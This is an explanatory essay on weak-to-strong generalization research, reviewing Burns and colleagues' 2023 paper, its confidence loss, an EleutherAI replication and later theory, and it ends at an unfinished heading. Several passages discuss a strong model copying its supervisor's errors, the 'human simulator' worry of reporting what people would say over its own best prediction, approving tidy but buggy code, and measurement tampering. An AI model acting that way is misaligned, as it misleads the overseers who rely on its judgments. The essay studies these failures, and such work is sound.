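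The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 Pythia copies, failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones succeeded before their accuracy leveled off and fluctuated. Students did better when a linear probe could already pick out the relevant concept in the pretrained model. On the harmlessness data, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the Pythia students' performance. It was also a better predictor than the model's accuracy at predicting text, the usual measure of pretraining progress.

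This is good evidence that the student needs pretraining, but it doesn't show which part of pretraining it needs. A model that has trained for longer has both seen more people judging answers and learned more about language in general. Yao and colleagues varied the amount of text, but not whether it included demonstrations of the task.

Yao and colleagues' mathematical model does separate the two. Each input is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the points vary most along one direction, *v*. The correct answer depends on the point's position along another direction, *v\**. Pretraining finds *v* from the points, without the answers. The overlap between the two directions, ρ = |*v* · *v\**|, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are the same. In simulations, the student beat its supervisor only when ρ was above a threshold. They also prove that, for the hard tasks they consider,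 a student starting from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels.

In this model, weak-to-strong generalization can happen even if nobody has demonstrated the task, which fits the DINO result, but the concept people want must be one of the main patterns in the data. Nobody knows whether superhuman judgments about safety would meet that condition. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that real pretraining is much more complicated than finding one direction.

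*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also supports the elicitation account with theory. In its proof, the student surpasses the supervisor by learning the target task while keeping its knowledge of other tasks, which the supervisor never had. PGR doesn't measure this advantage, because it only measures improvement on the target task.

### Is the best human work a ceiling?

The November 2025 essay treats the best human work in the pretraining text as a rough ceiling. It also concludes from the elicitation account that the student should generalize to cases the supervisor never covered only if the pretraining data included such cases.

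The author accepts that the way the network generalizes might let a student exceed both limits, but doesn't think the essay's mathematical fix, which targets mimicry, makes that any more likely.

One of the paper's chess experiments gives some support to the worry about new cases. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only. The models often improved on harder puzzles, rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as before finetuning, or slightly worse, even though the training labels were perfect.

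However, "the best of what is in the data" can be better than any one person's work. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess transcripts and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They show that this can happen when the model consistently chooses the moves to which it assigns the highest probability, because if players blunder in different ways, their common judgment is better than their individual play.

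Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the same idea with facts about people and places they had invented, which GPT-2 could not have learned in pretraining. They finetuned the model on paragraphs by 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer while the other 80 spread their mistakes over many wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common. If most of the experts had shared a misconception, the model would have favored it.

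Neither experiment used a weak supervisor, but both make the limit described in the essay less strict. A student model could exceed every individual by combining what many people know. If one expert knew the town where someone was born and another knew which country that town was in, the student might even be able to name the country of birth when neither expert could. This would still not be a skill with no basis in human work.

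The ceiling argument also assumes that the student learned its skills from human text. Burns and colleagues point out that future models may acquire superhuman abilities in other ways, such as through reinforcement learning. Human writing would not limit those abilities, but it also wouldn't contain examples of people using them, which could make them harder to elicit with weak labels. Researchers could test this by using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to teach a model a skill that no human text demonstrates, then measuring how much of that skill a weak supervisor's labels elicit.

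## Would a stronger student copy its supervisor's mistakes?

Finetuning rewards a student for matching its supervisor's labels, even the wrong ones, so the student with the best possible training score would copy its supervisor's mistakes, including on questions it could have answered correctly without help. A student that predicted its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero. The paper's students may therefore have beaten their supervisors only because they were bad at predicting them. If so, the effect should shrink as models improve, and it would be least reliable for the superhuman systems it is meant for.

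Burns and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They write that with infinite training data, a plainly finetuned student should imitate its supervisor perfectly. They also connect the problem to the "human simulator", an older worry in alignment theory that a superhuman model could learn to report what a person would say instead of its own best prediction.

### Signs of copying

Overfitting usually means that a model memorizes particular training examples after seeing them many times. A student can also overfit by learning the general pattern of a weak supervisor's errors, and this can happen before the student has seen all the data once.

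Burns and colleagues looked for signs of this copying by measuring each student's accuracy against the correct answers during training. In reward modeling, a student only slightly larger than its supervisor typically kept improving. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping each run when its accuracy peaked would have raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks.

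Finding that moment requires the answer key, so the researchers call stopping there "cheating". A fair alternative is to stop when the student best matches the weak labels on held-out examples. On the language tasks, cheating beat this alternative by about 10 points. The cheating scores may be slightly too high, since the maximum of a noisy series tends to be a lucky measurement, but a difference this large suggests that students were unlearning some correct answers.

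The researchers also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. If the supervisor gets 70 of 100 questions right, a perfect student will agree with it on exactly 70. If the two agree on 80, they must share at least 10 mistakes. With plain finetuning, agreement was high for all three families of tasks and all model sizes, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

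On a task with two possible answers, comparing how often a student agrees with its supervisor to how often it is correct gives a rough idea of how much it copied. Only questions the supervisor gets wrong can make the two rates differ, because there the student either repeats the mistake or answers correctly. Agreement is therefore higher than accuracy whenever the student repeats more than half of its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues mention agreement falling below accuracy only in a handful of settings with the auxiliary confidence loss. Students trained without that loss probably repeated at least half of their supervisors' mistakes in most settings, even while outperforming the supervisors overall.

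### Larger students copied less

Burns and colleagues found that larger students consistently agreed less with their supervisors, especially on questions the supervisors got wrong. This happened even though larger students had more capacity to copy errors and the researchers trained them to match the same labels without stopping early. The trend also held when the researchers used the models' probabilities instead of their final answers.

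This is compatible with the finding that students overfit more when the gap is large. A large student can correct many mistakes early in training, lose some of those corrections later, and still finish with fewer copied mistakes than a small student that never corrected many.

The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited finetuning data. They cite two earlier distillation studies in which models had surprising difficulty matching other models' predictions despite having enough capacity.

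The trend is weaker evidence for this than it looks. When a question has two possible answers and the supervisor picks the wrong one, a student that disagrees with the supervisor is right. Larger models answer more science questions correctly, so they would disagree more often on these questions even if they could have learned to predict the supervisor's answers. The measurement shows that they copied fewer errors, but not that they were unable to copy them.

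A commenter on the 60-second LessWrong summary of the paper wondered whether GPT-4 fails to match a much smaller model because finetuning mostly changes a model's style and leaves its core abilities alone. That would matter more for a chatbot than for these tasks, where the labels are probabilities for two possible answers, with no style to imitate.

### Making the mistakes easy to predict

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by putting the supervisor's verdict in the prompt. They added a sentence such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" to every question, with the verdict taken from the weak label. A student could then match the weak labels by repeating the verdict, without considering the science.

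Average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. The students had become almost exact copies of their supervisors. The average was only 0.046 even with the confidence loss, which had achieved about 0.8 on the original tasks, though results varied a lot between tasks.

Larger students copied fewer errors in one experiment, while students in the other copied nearly everything, because the two experiments made different things easier. Pretraining a larger model on more human text teaches it a lot about science but very little about the mistakes of one particular small model. Increasing the student's size therefore made the correct answer easier to find without making the supervisor much easier to predict. Adding the verdict to the prompt mainly made the supervisor easier to predict.

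A superhuman model supervised by people could find both easy, because its pretraining text would contain a lot about how people reason and what they overlook. Burns and colleagues concede that their setup only partly captures this problem.

The LessWrong summary is similarly cautious. Its author asks whether the students predicted the truth only because they couldn't simulate the weak labels, and answers "Maybe." They call the test with the verdict in the prompt somewhat toy-like and mention working on a better one. The criticism is fair, since a model writing code would have to infer a reviewer's verdict rather than read it in the prompt. Labels based on popular misconceptions would be a more realistic test, because a model can learn from ordinary text both that a belief is false and that many people hold it.

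Another of the paper's experiments varies predictability less drastically. Burns and colleagues ran a medium-sized GPT-4-family model on the SciQ questions, recorded its internal features, and trained simple classifiers on them. The supervisors could use only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features, and their accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 84.5%. The student could use every feature, so it could always reproduce its supervisor by ignoring the extra ones. The researchers then compared three kinds of labels:

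| Source of the labels | Which errors could the student predict? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier with fewer features | All of them | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| Correct labels with random flips, at the same accuracy | None of them | Much more accurate than the labels |
| The 300-feature classifier's labels with random flips added | The classifier's errors, but not the flips | About as accurate as the 300-feature classifier |

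The last row is the most informative. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy returned to that of the classifier without the noise. People make both kinds of error. A student can average out the noise from a tired labeler who occasionally presses the wrong button, but it learns to trust a confident tone if the labeler always does.

The researchers also tried to use this idea to improve training by adding random noise to ordinary weak labels. The students simulated their supervisors less well, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. Random noise makes the labels harder to predict, but it doesn't remove the systematic errors, and it hides some of the correct information.

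On three language datasets, the researchers kept the number of wrong labels fixed and changed only where the errors fell. Different versions put them on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the questions a well-trained large model was least sure about, or the ones it got right most confidently. Students learned the long-prompt errors much faster than a weak model's natural errors, but with random errors they often kept improving throughout training. Because results varied so enormously, a supervisor's accuracy is not enough to predict how well its student will do. Nobody knows which of these artificial patterns human errors would most resemble, and Burns and colleagues warn that the patterns that produce the best results, such as random noise, are very unlike the errors people make.

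### Can a better student do worse?

In the Alignment Forum thread, the commenter who supported letting the student run experiments argues that a student could perform worse as it gets better at learning how its supervisor generalizes. This would happen if the supervisor makes systematic mistakes that only the student's own tendencies correct. The commenter calls this a likely "uncanny valley" and thinks performance might recover once the student also learns how much the supervisor would want it to rely on its own judgment.

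Suppose a reviewer approves tidy code with a hidden bug. A student with a poor model of the reviewer might flag the bug because it knows what bugs look like. A student with a better model could predict the reviewer's approval and copy it. A student with an even better model could also predict that the reviewer would withdraw the approval after someone pointed out the bug.

But training wouldn't reward the third student for using its knowledge of the supervisor's intentions if the label were still "approved". The training procedure would have to change to reward this, for example by letting the student ask about the bug and replacing the label with the reviewer's considered answer. Without such a change, a more capable student won't necessarily get out of the valley.

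### A textbook full of typos

The November 2025 essay uses Bayesian statistics, in which a learner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its confidence toward those that best predict the data. If a strong model can represent everything a weak one can, one of its hypotheses should match the weak model, and enough of the weak model's labels should lead it to favor that hypothesis. The author wants to explain why this often doesn't happen.

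The essay compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. If the reader considers only grammatical sentences, and most of the typos are ungrammatical, none of the reader's hypotheses will predict the typos. The reader has to accept some error and learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught.

For a more formal version, the essay's author relies on *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), which proves that a student can surpass its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. The author admits to not having absorbed the technical arguments, but correctly summarizes the main idea, which is that the student has to treat similar cases similarly.

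Lang and colleagues illustrate it with film reviews. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. It mislabels a glowing review that says "the villain is a horrible man", but would correctly label a paraphrase that says "the villain is an incredible brute". A student that gives both versions the same label can't match the teacher on both. If most mislabeled reviews have many correctly labeled paraphrases, such a student would match fewer of the teacher's labels by copying its mistakes than by correcting them.

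The proof turns this into a limit on the student's error. For the labeled reviews that are truly positive, or those that are truly negative, and for a student that always gives a review and its paraphrases the same verdict, the limit is:

student's true error ≤ student's disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

Here α is the share of these reviews that the teacher mislabels. The number c measures how well paraphrases connect the correctly labeled reviews to the mislabeled ones. If c is 0.8, a typical half of the correctly labeled reviews is connected by paraphrase to at least 40% of the mislabeled ones. The full theorem adds a penalty for students that are not always consistent.

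Suppose α is 10% and c is 0.8. The last term is then 0.1 × (1 − 1.2), or −2%. A consistent student that disagrees with 5% of the labels has a true error of at most 3%, compared with the teacher's 10%. A consistent student can't match every label, because its true error would have to be below zero. If c is 0, the limit is the student's disagreement plus the teacher's error, which doesn't rule out a student that copies every mistake.

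Lang and colleagues checked this on IMDb film reviews. The student was a simple classifier that used text features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. The student errors are the worst of five training runs:

| True sentiment | Measured c | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews, where the connections were strong, but made no net corrections where they were weaker. It also did reasonably well on reviews the rule had left unlabeled, with error rates of 16% and 29%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This was a small test, with one dataset and one simple rule, but the theory correctly predicted which of the two groups would improve.

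How the student represents text matters a great deal here. Lang and colleagues note that a student that only counts words could put all its weight on "horrible" and "incredible", reproduce the teacher's rule perfectly and learn nothing else. A large language model can also tell whether a review contains a particular word. It will correct the teacher only if its training leads it to judge the review's meaning instead. The theorem assumes this kind of consistency but doesn't show that stronger students have more of it.

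Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three other ways a student can improve on its teacher. They prove that a student can make up for a teacher that fitted its own training data too closely by using a stronger penalty on complicated solutions. A student can also outperform its teacher if its penalty favors solutions closer to the true one. In the third case, the student learns the easy features of a task from the teacher and gets the harder ones from its own pretraining.

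These mechanisms can stop working as training continues. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studied a linear image network teaching a slightly more complex one. With plenty of data, the student corrected the teacher's labels early in training, but training it too long could make it worse again. Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in reward modeling, although the networks in the proof are far simpler than GPT-4.

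*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) makes the distinction between random and systematic errors precise for linear regression. In its analysis, the student strongly dampens the teacher's error from noise in directions of the data that the student has not learned from the teacher. It can't fix a structural gap, which is something the teacher can't represent at all. Matching such a teacher forces the student to discard information it could otherwise have learned. The experiment with the 300-feature classifier had the same outcome.

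Students also can't correct mistakes that they would have made themselves. This is consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that students gain more when they differ more from their supervisors. A model trained on human writing may share many of its human supervisors' misconceptions. In those cases, a high agreement score wouldn't be reassuring, because both would accept the same wrong answer.

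### Does mimicry return in the limit?

Even so, the effect may not last, according to the November 2025 essay. It argues that if the gap between the models keeps growing, the student will eventually be able to represent the supervisor's errors, and with enough data it will learn them.

The first step is not obvious, because a student can have every hypothesis its supervisor has and still be unable to imitate it. In the essay's example, a weak model is undecided between two hypotheses, that a coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails. Many separate samples from this model produce a mixed sequence, such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, which looks like flips of a fair coin. The strong model has both of the weak model's hypotheses, but it may not have one for a fair coin.

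A commenter objected that this supervisor never behaves like a fair coin, since it believes in either all heads or all tails. The author explained that each sample was an independent draw and offered a better example, in which 90% of a weak model's outputs are aligned with what people want and the rest are misaligned. A student with only the hypotheses "aligned" and "misaligned" will settle on "aligned", because it fits best. A stronger student may also have the hypothesis "aligned 90% of the time" and imitate that mix instead.

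This can be worked out with numbers. The essay's hypotheses are too strict for ordinary Bayesian learning, because a single misaligned output would rule out "always aligned". So suppose the student's main hypothesis is "aligned 99% of the time", and it sees 100 outputs, 90 of them aligned. The hypothesis "aligned 90% of the time" makes these outputs about 1.9 million times as likely:

(0.90/0.99)⁹⁰ × (0.10/0.01)¹⁰ ≈ 1.9 million

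If the student initially gave this second hypothesis a billionth of the probability of the first, the first would still be more probable after 100 outputs. After 200 outputs with the same mix, the second would be about 3,500 times as probable as the first. A strong initial bias toward good behavior only delays this change, as long as the student can represent the mixture and keeps receiving data. The author cautions that the coin model probably understates the role of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, so the calculation shows the direction in which training pushes a model but not how soon a real model would change.

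In a footnote, the essay's author argues that even a student that can't predict individual typos might learn how often they occur and make its own at the same rate. The author finds this argument so compelling that they are confused about why students do better. Students may do better partly because a classifier usually gives its most probable answer. A student that thinks each label has a 10% chance of being a random error will still choose the correct answer every time, much as the chess model studied by Zhang and colleagues could avoid individual players' blunders. But if the supervisor reliably gets a particular kind of question wrong, its mistake becomes the most probable label, so choosing the most probable answer no longer avoids the mistake.

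The essay compares imitation to emulating an old game console, which takes much more computing power than the console itself had. By this analogy, a student might need to be far stronger than its supervisor to imitate it perfectly. That would explain why 2023 models mostly escaped the problem, but superhuman models would be vulnerable because they would, by definition, be far stronger than their supervisors. The author adds that human students often learn to "guess the teacher's password" without being much more capable than the teacher.

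The experiments show no clear sign of such a limit on language tasks, where larger students copied fewer errors. But the essay points out that GPT-4 might have imitated a finetuned GPT-2 much more easily if it had read large amounts of that model's text. People wrote most of the text these models learned from, so human supervisors are already in this position. How much of the supervisor's text the student has read is therefore at least as important as the difference in size, but the paper's main experiments varied only the size.

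### Limiting how much the labels count

As a remedy, the essay proposes treating a weak model's labels as weaker evidence than real observations. It does this with virtual evidence, which changes a statement's odds by a chosen amount, whereas an ordinary Bayesian update on the statement sets its probability to 1. For example, virtual evidence might double a student's odds that an answer is correct from 2:1 (a probability of two thirds) to 4:1 (four fifths), which makes the student more confident but still able to revise its estimate.

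Softer updates alone would only delay the problem, because enough of them would still push the student toward imitation. So the author also proposes limiting the labels' total influence by making each new one count for less. For example, the first label might double the odds, the second multiply them by the square root of 2, the third by the fourth root of 2, and so on. No number of labels could then multiply the odds by more than 4. In the earlier example, imitation started out a billion times less plausible than good behavior, so it would always remain less plausible.

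The author says the formal details are rushed because of a midnight deadline. He or she doesn't define how to measure a label's influence on a neural network, and suggests only that a suitable measure probably exists. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a network, is a rough equivalent.

Stopping training early is another crude way to limit the labels' influence, and the paper's results suggest it could help. But the researchers needed the correct answers to find the best stopping point, which shows how hard the limit is to set.

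The essay also recommends giving more weight to labels the weak model is confident about. Burns and colleagues tried a simple version of this, training students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but the benefit disappeared once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. A filter like this would also keep any mistakes the supervisor was confident about.

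Limiting how much the labels influence the student weakens correct labels as well as wrong ones. If the student already strongly favors the behavior people want, a little evidence is enough to select that behavior, and the limit protects the student from learning the supervisor's errors later. If the student favors something else, the limit could prevent good labels from correcting it. The remedy therefore depends on whether pretraining has already made the desired behavior more natural to the model than imitating its supervisor.

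## What did the auxiliary confidence loss show, and has anything worked better?

The auxiliary confidence loss is another way to limit the influence of the weak labels. During training, Burns and colleagues blended the student's own current answers into its supervisor's labels. This produced the most impressive number in the paper, and two of the forum responses tried to explain why it worked.

### How the loss works

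A loss measures how far a model's output is from a target, and training adjusts the model to lower it. For a question with two possible answers, the standard choice is cross-entropy. If the student gives a probability p and the target is q, the cross-entropy is:

CE(p, q) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals q. In plain finetuning, the only target is the weak label. The confidence loss adds a second target:

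Loss = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

For a science question x with a candidate answer, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is correct, and f_w(x) is the weak supervisor's. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much this rounded prediction counts. The expression is equivalent to cross-entropy with one blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x).

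Suppose the student assigns an 80% probability to an answer being correct, but the weak label is 30%. The student's prediction rounds to 1. With α at 0.5, the blended target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. With α at 0.75, it is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825.

| α | Target | What happens to the student's 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain finetuning) | 0.30 | It moves toward 30%, so the student eventually changes its answer |
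| 0.5 | 0.65 | It moves toward 65%, so the student keeps its answer |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | It rises slightly, so the student keeps its answer |

Burns and colleagues raised α linearly from 0 to its maximum, 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, over the first 20% of training. The labels therefore count most at the beginning, when the student is still learning what the task is. In the example, the target rises above 0.5 once α passes about 0.29, which happens 8% of the way through training for the largest students and 11% for the others.

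After this warm-up, the labels have little direct effect on any single answer. If one of the largest students makes a prediction that rounds to 1, the target can't fall below 0.75, even if the supervisor's label is 0. The labels can still change that answer indirectly, because training on one question also affects the student's answers to others.

The researchers set the threshold t separately for each batch of training questions, rather than fixing it at 50%, so that exactly half of the student's predictions rounded to 1. Otherwise, a student could become very confident by giving the same answer to everything. The example above assumes that 80% was in the top half of its batch. If most of the other predictions had been higher, the 80% would have rounded to 0, and the student would have moved away from its answer.

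Splitting each batch in half makes sense for the paper's balanced language datasets. This balancing made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but it helped significantly in a few settings. It is practical only for tasks with few possible answers, and it requires knowing roughly how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating those frequencies from the weak model's predictions when the data is unbalanced.

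### When the student starts out wrong

The confidence loss preserves a student's mistakes in the same way as its correct answers. Suppose the candidate answer in the example is wrong, so the weak label of 30% correctly favored rejecting it. The targets are still 0.65 and 0.825, so the student keeps its wrong answer, whereas plain finetuning on the label would have corrected it.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the student is right when it disagrees with the supervisor. Suppose they disagree on 30 out of 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and the student is right on 20 while the supervisor is right on the other 10. Reinforcing the student's answers then protects 20 correct answers and 10 mistakes. If the student is right on only 16, reinforcement protects 16 correct answers and 14 mistakes, so it barely helps.

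The difference between those two numbers is also the student's lead over its supervisor in accuracy, which is 10 points in the first case and 2 in the second. So the loss should help most when the student is already well ahead of its supervisor early in training, and should hurt when the student is behind.

### Where it helped

On language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many of the 22 datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. But smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with plain finetuning. The loss also helped little, and sometimes hurt, when supervisor and student were close in size. The same was true on datasets where larger models eventually perform worse even with correct labels, so a large student's confidence is a poor guide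 to the right answer.

The largest students also trained with a higher α, so some of their advantage could come from that setting rather than their size.

Some evidence also suggests that the loss worked for the intended reason. It reduced students' agreement with their supervisors mainly on questions the supervisors got wrong. Some fall in agreement was inevitable because the loss penalizes disagreement less, but a student that disagreed indiscriminately would have rejected many correct labels too. The loss also reduced overfitting to the weak labels. When the gap between the models was large, using the correct labels to choose when to stop training added about 15 points of PGR under plain finetuning, compared with about 5 under the confidence loss.

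None of this carried over to reward modeling. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues say that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". One possible reason is that students with plain finetuning were barely ahead of their supervisors on this task. If a student leads by one point and disagrees with its supervisor on 15 questions out of 100, it is right on 8 of them and wrong on 7, so making it more confident would gain almost nothing.

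The extra training on the text of the conversations worked best for reward modeling. Combining it with "cheating" early stopping brought PGR to about 30–40%.

For chess, the researchers used bootstrapping, in which the smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels a fresh set for the next, and so on. Plain finetuning had worked better on chess when the student was not much larger than its supervisor, so several small steps seemed more promising than one big one. With two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising as the final student grew, whereas without them it had leveled off. But in preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

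So the best method differed for each family of tasks, and the researchers needed correct answers to identify it. If people supervising a superhuman model used the confidence loss on a task that behaved like reward modeling, they might not be able to tell from the training process that it had failed.

Burns and colleagues also tried many other techniques that did not work consistently. Two simpler losses that pushed the student's probabilities away from 50% helped in early tests with linear probes, but generally did less well than the main confidence loss in finetuning. Another loss, which used the product of the student's and supervisor's probabilities as the target, improved on plain finetuning on two language tasks, but by less than the main confidence loss did. Standard ways of limiting how much a model changes in training, such as stronger weight decay and dropout, produced no significant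 gains.

One of these failures is relevant to the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which a student corrects its teacher because it treats paraphrases alike. Burns and colleagues had the students rephrase their training questions, then rewarded them for answering both versions the same way. This didn't help on the language datasets they selected, though they caution that they did not tune each method carefully. Large pretrained models may already be consistent enough that the extra reward adds little.

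### What "close to GPT-3.5-level" covers

According to the abstract, GPT-4 came close to "GPT-3.5-level performance on NLP tasks" when trained with the confidence loss and a GPT-2-level supervisor. The natural language processing (NLP) tasks were 22 datasets of two-way choices. In the announcement, the researchers put the typical result a little lower, between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The phrase therefore describes how accurately a model chooses between two labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect". The students did not write essays, hold conversations or produce working code, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 became as useful as GPT-3.5 in general. It doesn't cover chess or reward modeling either. It is also a typical result across datasets, so it is a poor guide to the ones where the loss did harm.

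The announcement's opening claim about eliciting most of GPT-4's capabilities is broader than this evidence supports. More accurately, GPT-4 recovered most of the difference in test scores on a typical language dataset. Even there, training on weak labels instead of correct ones lowered GPT-4's performance by roughly one model generation.

Burns and colleagues are more direct about the limits in the introduction to the conference version, where they call poor performance on reward modeling "even with our best methods" an important limitation.

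### Rounding off the teacher

In the Alignment Forum thread, one commenter thought it might be worth working out what the confidence loss was doing. They compared it to a human student who says "Ah yes, I know what you're doing" and rounds off the teacher to the nearest concept the student is confident in, but added that it wasn't clear how good a guide this intuition was.

The doubt is justified, because the formula rounds a probability, such as 0.8 to 1, separately for each question and contains nothing about concepts. Something like the commenter's picture could still emerge, because all the answers come from the same network. If the early labels make the student lean toward the concept "is this scientifically correct?", which it already represents well, raising its confidence on thousands of questions at once might strengthen that concept and weaken whatever it had learned about the supervisor's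 peculiar errors.

But the nearest concept isn't always the one the teacher had in mind. A human student who thinks a grammar lesson is about spelling can be just as confident. And if the most natural concept for the student model is "what would my teacher say?", rounding off would make it imitate the teacher more closely.

This last possibility is the main objection in Greenblatt's post on measurement tampering. Greenblatt sees the hope behind the confidence loss as a bet that truth is very salient to the student and the supervisor's predictions are less so. A concept is salient if training readily brings it out in a model that already represents it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, an earlier paper by Burns and others, relied on a related bet. It looked for truth inside a model by searching for answers that are consistent with each other.

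According to Greenblatt, neither confidence nor consistency is enough if "what humans think" is more salient to the model than "what is true". He considers this very likely for models pretrained on human text, and expects the same problem in models that learn to predict measurements of the world that are often tampered with.

The problem can arise with a popular misconception, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Suppose the student model represents both what is true and what most people believe, and popular belief is more salient. It might start with an 80% probability that the claim is true. If a labeler who shares the misconception gives it 90%, the blended target is 95% with α at 0.5, and the student becomes more confident in the error. If a well-informed labeler gives it 10%, the target is still 55%, or 77.5% with α at 0.75, so the student keeps the misconception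 even though the label was right.

The paper's own test with the supervisor's verdict in the prompt supports Greenblatt. Putting it there made the verdict about as salient as possible, and even students trained with the confidence loss mostly copied it. It is still unclear how salient human opinion is in a large pretrained model when nobody writes it into the prompt. In a model trained on many debunkings of the brain myth, the truth may be more salient than the mistake, but there would be no debunkings of a mistake that almost every writer makes.

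Burns and colleagues did not find a technique that reliably improved results. Greenblatt also takes this as some evidence that no technique robustly produces weak-to-strong generalization in general, and therefore recommends working on special cases with more structure to exploit, such as detecting measurement tampering.

This was weak evidence in December 2023, as the word "some" suggests, because only one team had tried about a dozen methods, many of them briefly. If the inference is sound, the evidence should have become stronger if other researchers also tried and failed, and weaker if they succeeded.

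### A replication with smaller models

EleutherAI reproduced the basic effect with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B, and also tested the confidence loss and several alternatives. It started with 25 datasets, most of them from the OpenAI paper, and dropped four on which every model was almost perfect, leaving 21.

EleutherAI measured performance with ROC AUC instead of accuracy. This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. It then compared ordinary cross-entropy with three other losses:

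- **Log-confidence loss** is the method from the OpenAI paper, with α at 0.5.
- **Entropy loss** uses the student's own probability, such as 0.8, without rounding it to 1 first.
- **Confidence-window loss** trains the student only on questions it is still unsure about.

None of the alternative losses was convincingly better than cross-entropy. The log-confidence loss came closest, with a better result on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two losses were equally good, it would do at least that well by chance only about 1.3% of the time. But statistical tests that also consider the size of each difference gave weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. The log-confidence loss probably produced small gains on many datasets and larger drops on a few. Those drops matter more than the count to someone who needs a method to work on one particular task, such as detecting dangerous code.

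This doesn't contradict OpenAI's jump from 25% to 80%, because EleutherAI's models were much smaller. If GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters, as EleutherAI assumed, EleutherAI's estimates imply that Llama 3 8B corresponds to a student with about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's training compute. That student would have only about 250 times its supervisor's compute, compared with up to ten million times in OpenAI's experiments. The original paper also shows little effect from the confidence loss in this range. EleutherAI's results support the finding that the loss does little for smaller students, but they can't confirm the large gain that made the loss famous. EleutherAI warns that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

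Other interventions did no better. EleutherAI had the trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of the large model on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI also trained simple classifiers on Llama's internal activations and used them to remove or replace suspicious labels, but on many datasets this did worse than plain finetuning.

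EleutherAI suggests that plain finetuning may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That would be encouraging for weak-to-strong generalization but would leave little room for better methods to improve the results. Because results varied between datasets, EleutherAI also concludes that anyone using weak-to-strong methods on a superhuman model would need a "validation set", a source of answers more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

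### Newer losses and filters

Researchers have since proposed many replacements for the original loss. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes an adaptive version, which changes the balance between the weak labels and the student's own predictions during training, and methods that combine several weak supervisors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lists alternatives that measure the distance between student and supervisor differently, and uses the original confidence loss as a baseline.

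A better blend of the two sources may not be enough, for theoretical reasons. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyzes three approaches, including brief finetuning on weak labels. In its mathematical framework, brief finetuning does not converge on the correct answers even with unlimited data. Mixing information from two biased sources generally doesn't help either, because the result is still biased. The confidence loss is a mixture of this kind, although the proof concerns simpler methods. If the student and the supervisor share a mistake, no value of α will remove it. The paper proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties, but describes it as impractical to implement.

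Filtering the labels has produced better results. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal representations whether each weak label is correct, and keeps only those predicted to be correct. Students trained on the filtered labels often matched students trained on correct ones, and sometimes surpassed them. The gains also accumulated when each student became the next supervisor, a process similar to the bootstrapping that Burns and colleagues had found useful mainly for chess.

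These results are much stronger than anything in the 2023 paper, but they depend on access to the weak supervisor's internal activations. Researchers can learn what a small model's activations look like when it is about to make a mistake, whereas a human labeler can at most state a level of confidence. *Trust Functions* leaves noisy human labels to future work. Until someone tests the method on them, it is better evidence that weak models' errors can be detected than that human errors can.

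### Nine agents and an answer key

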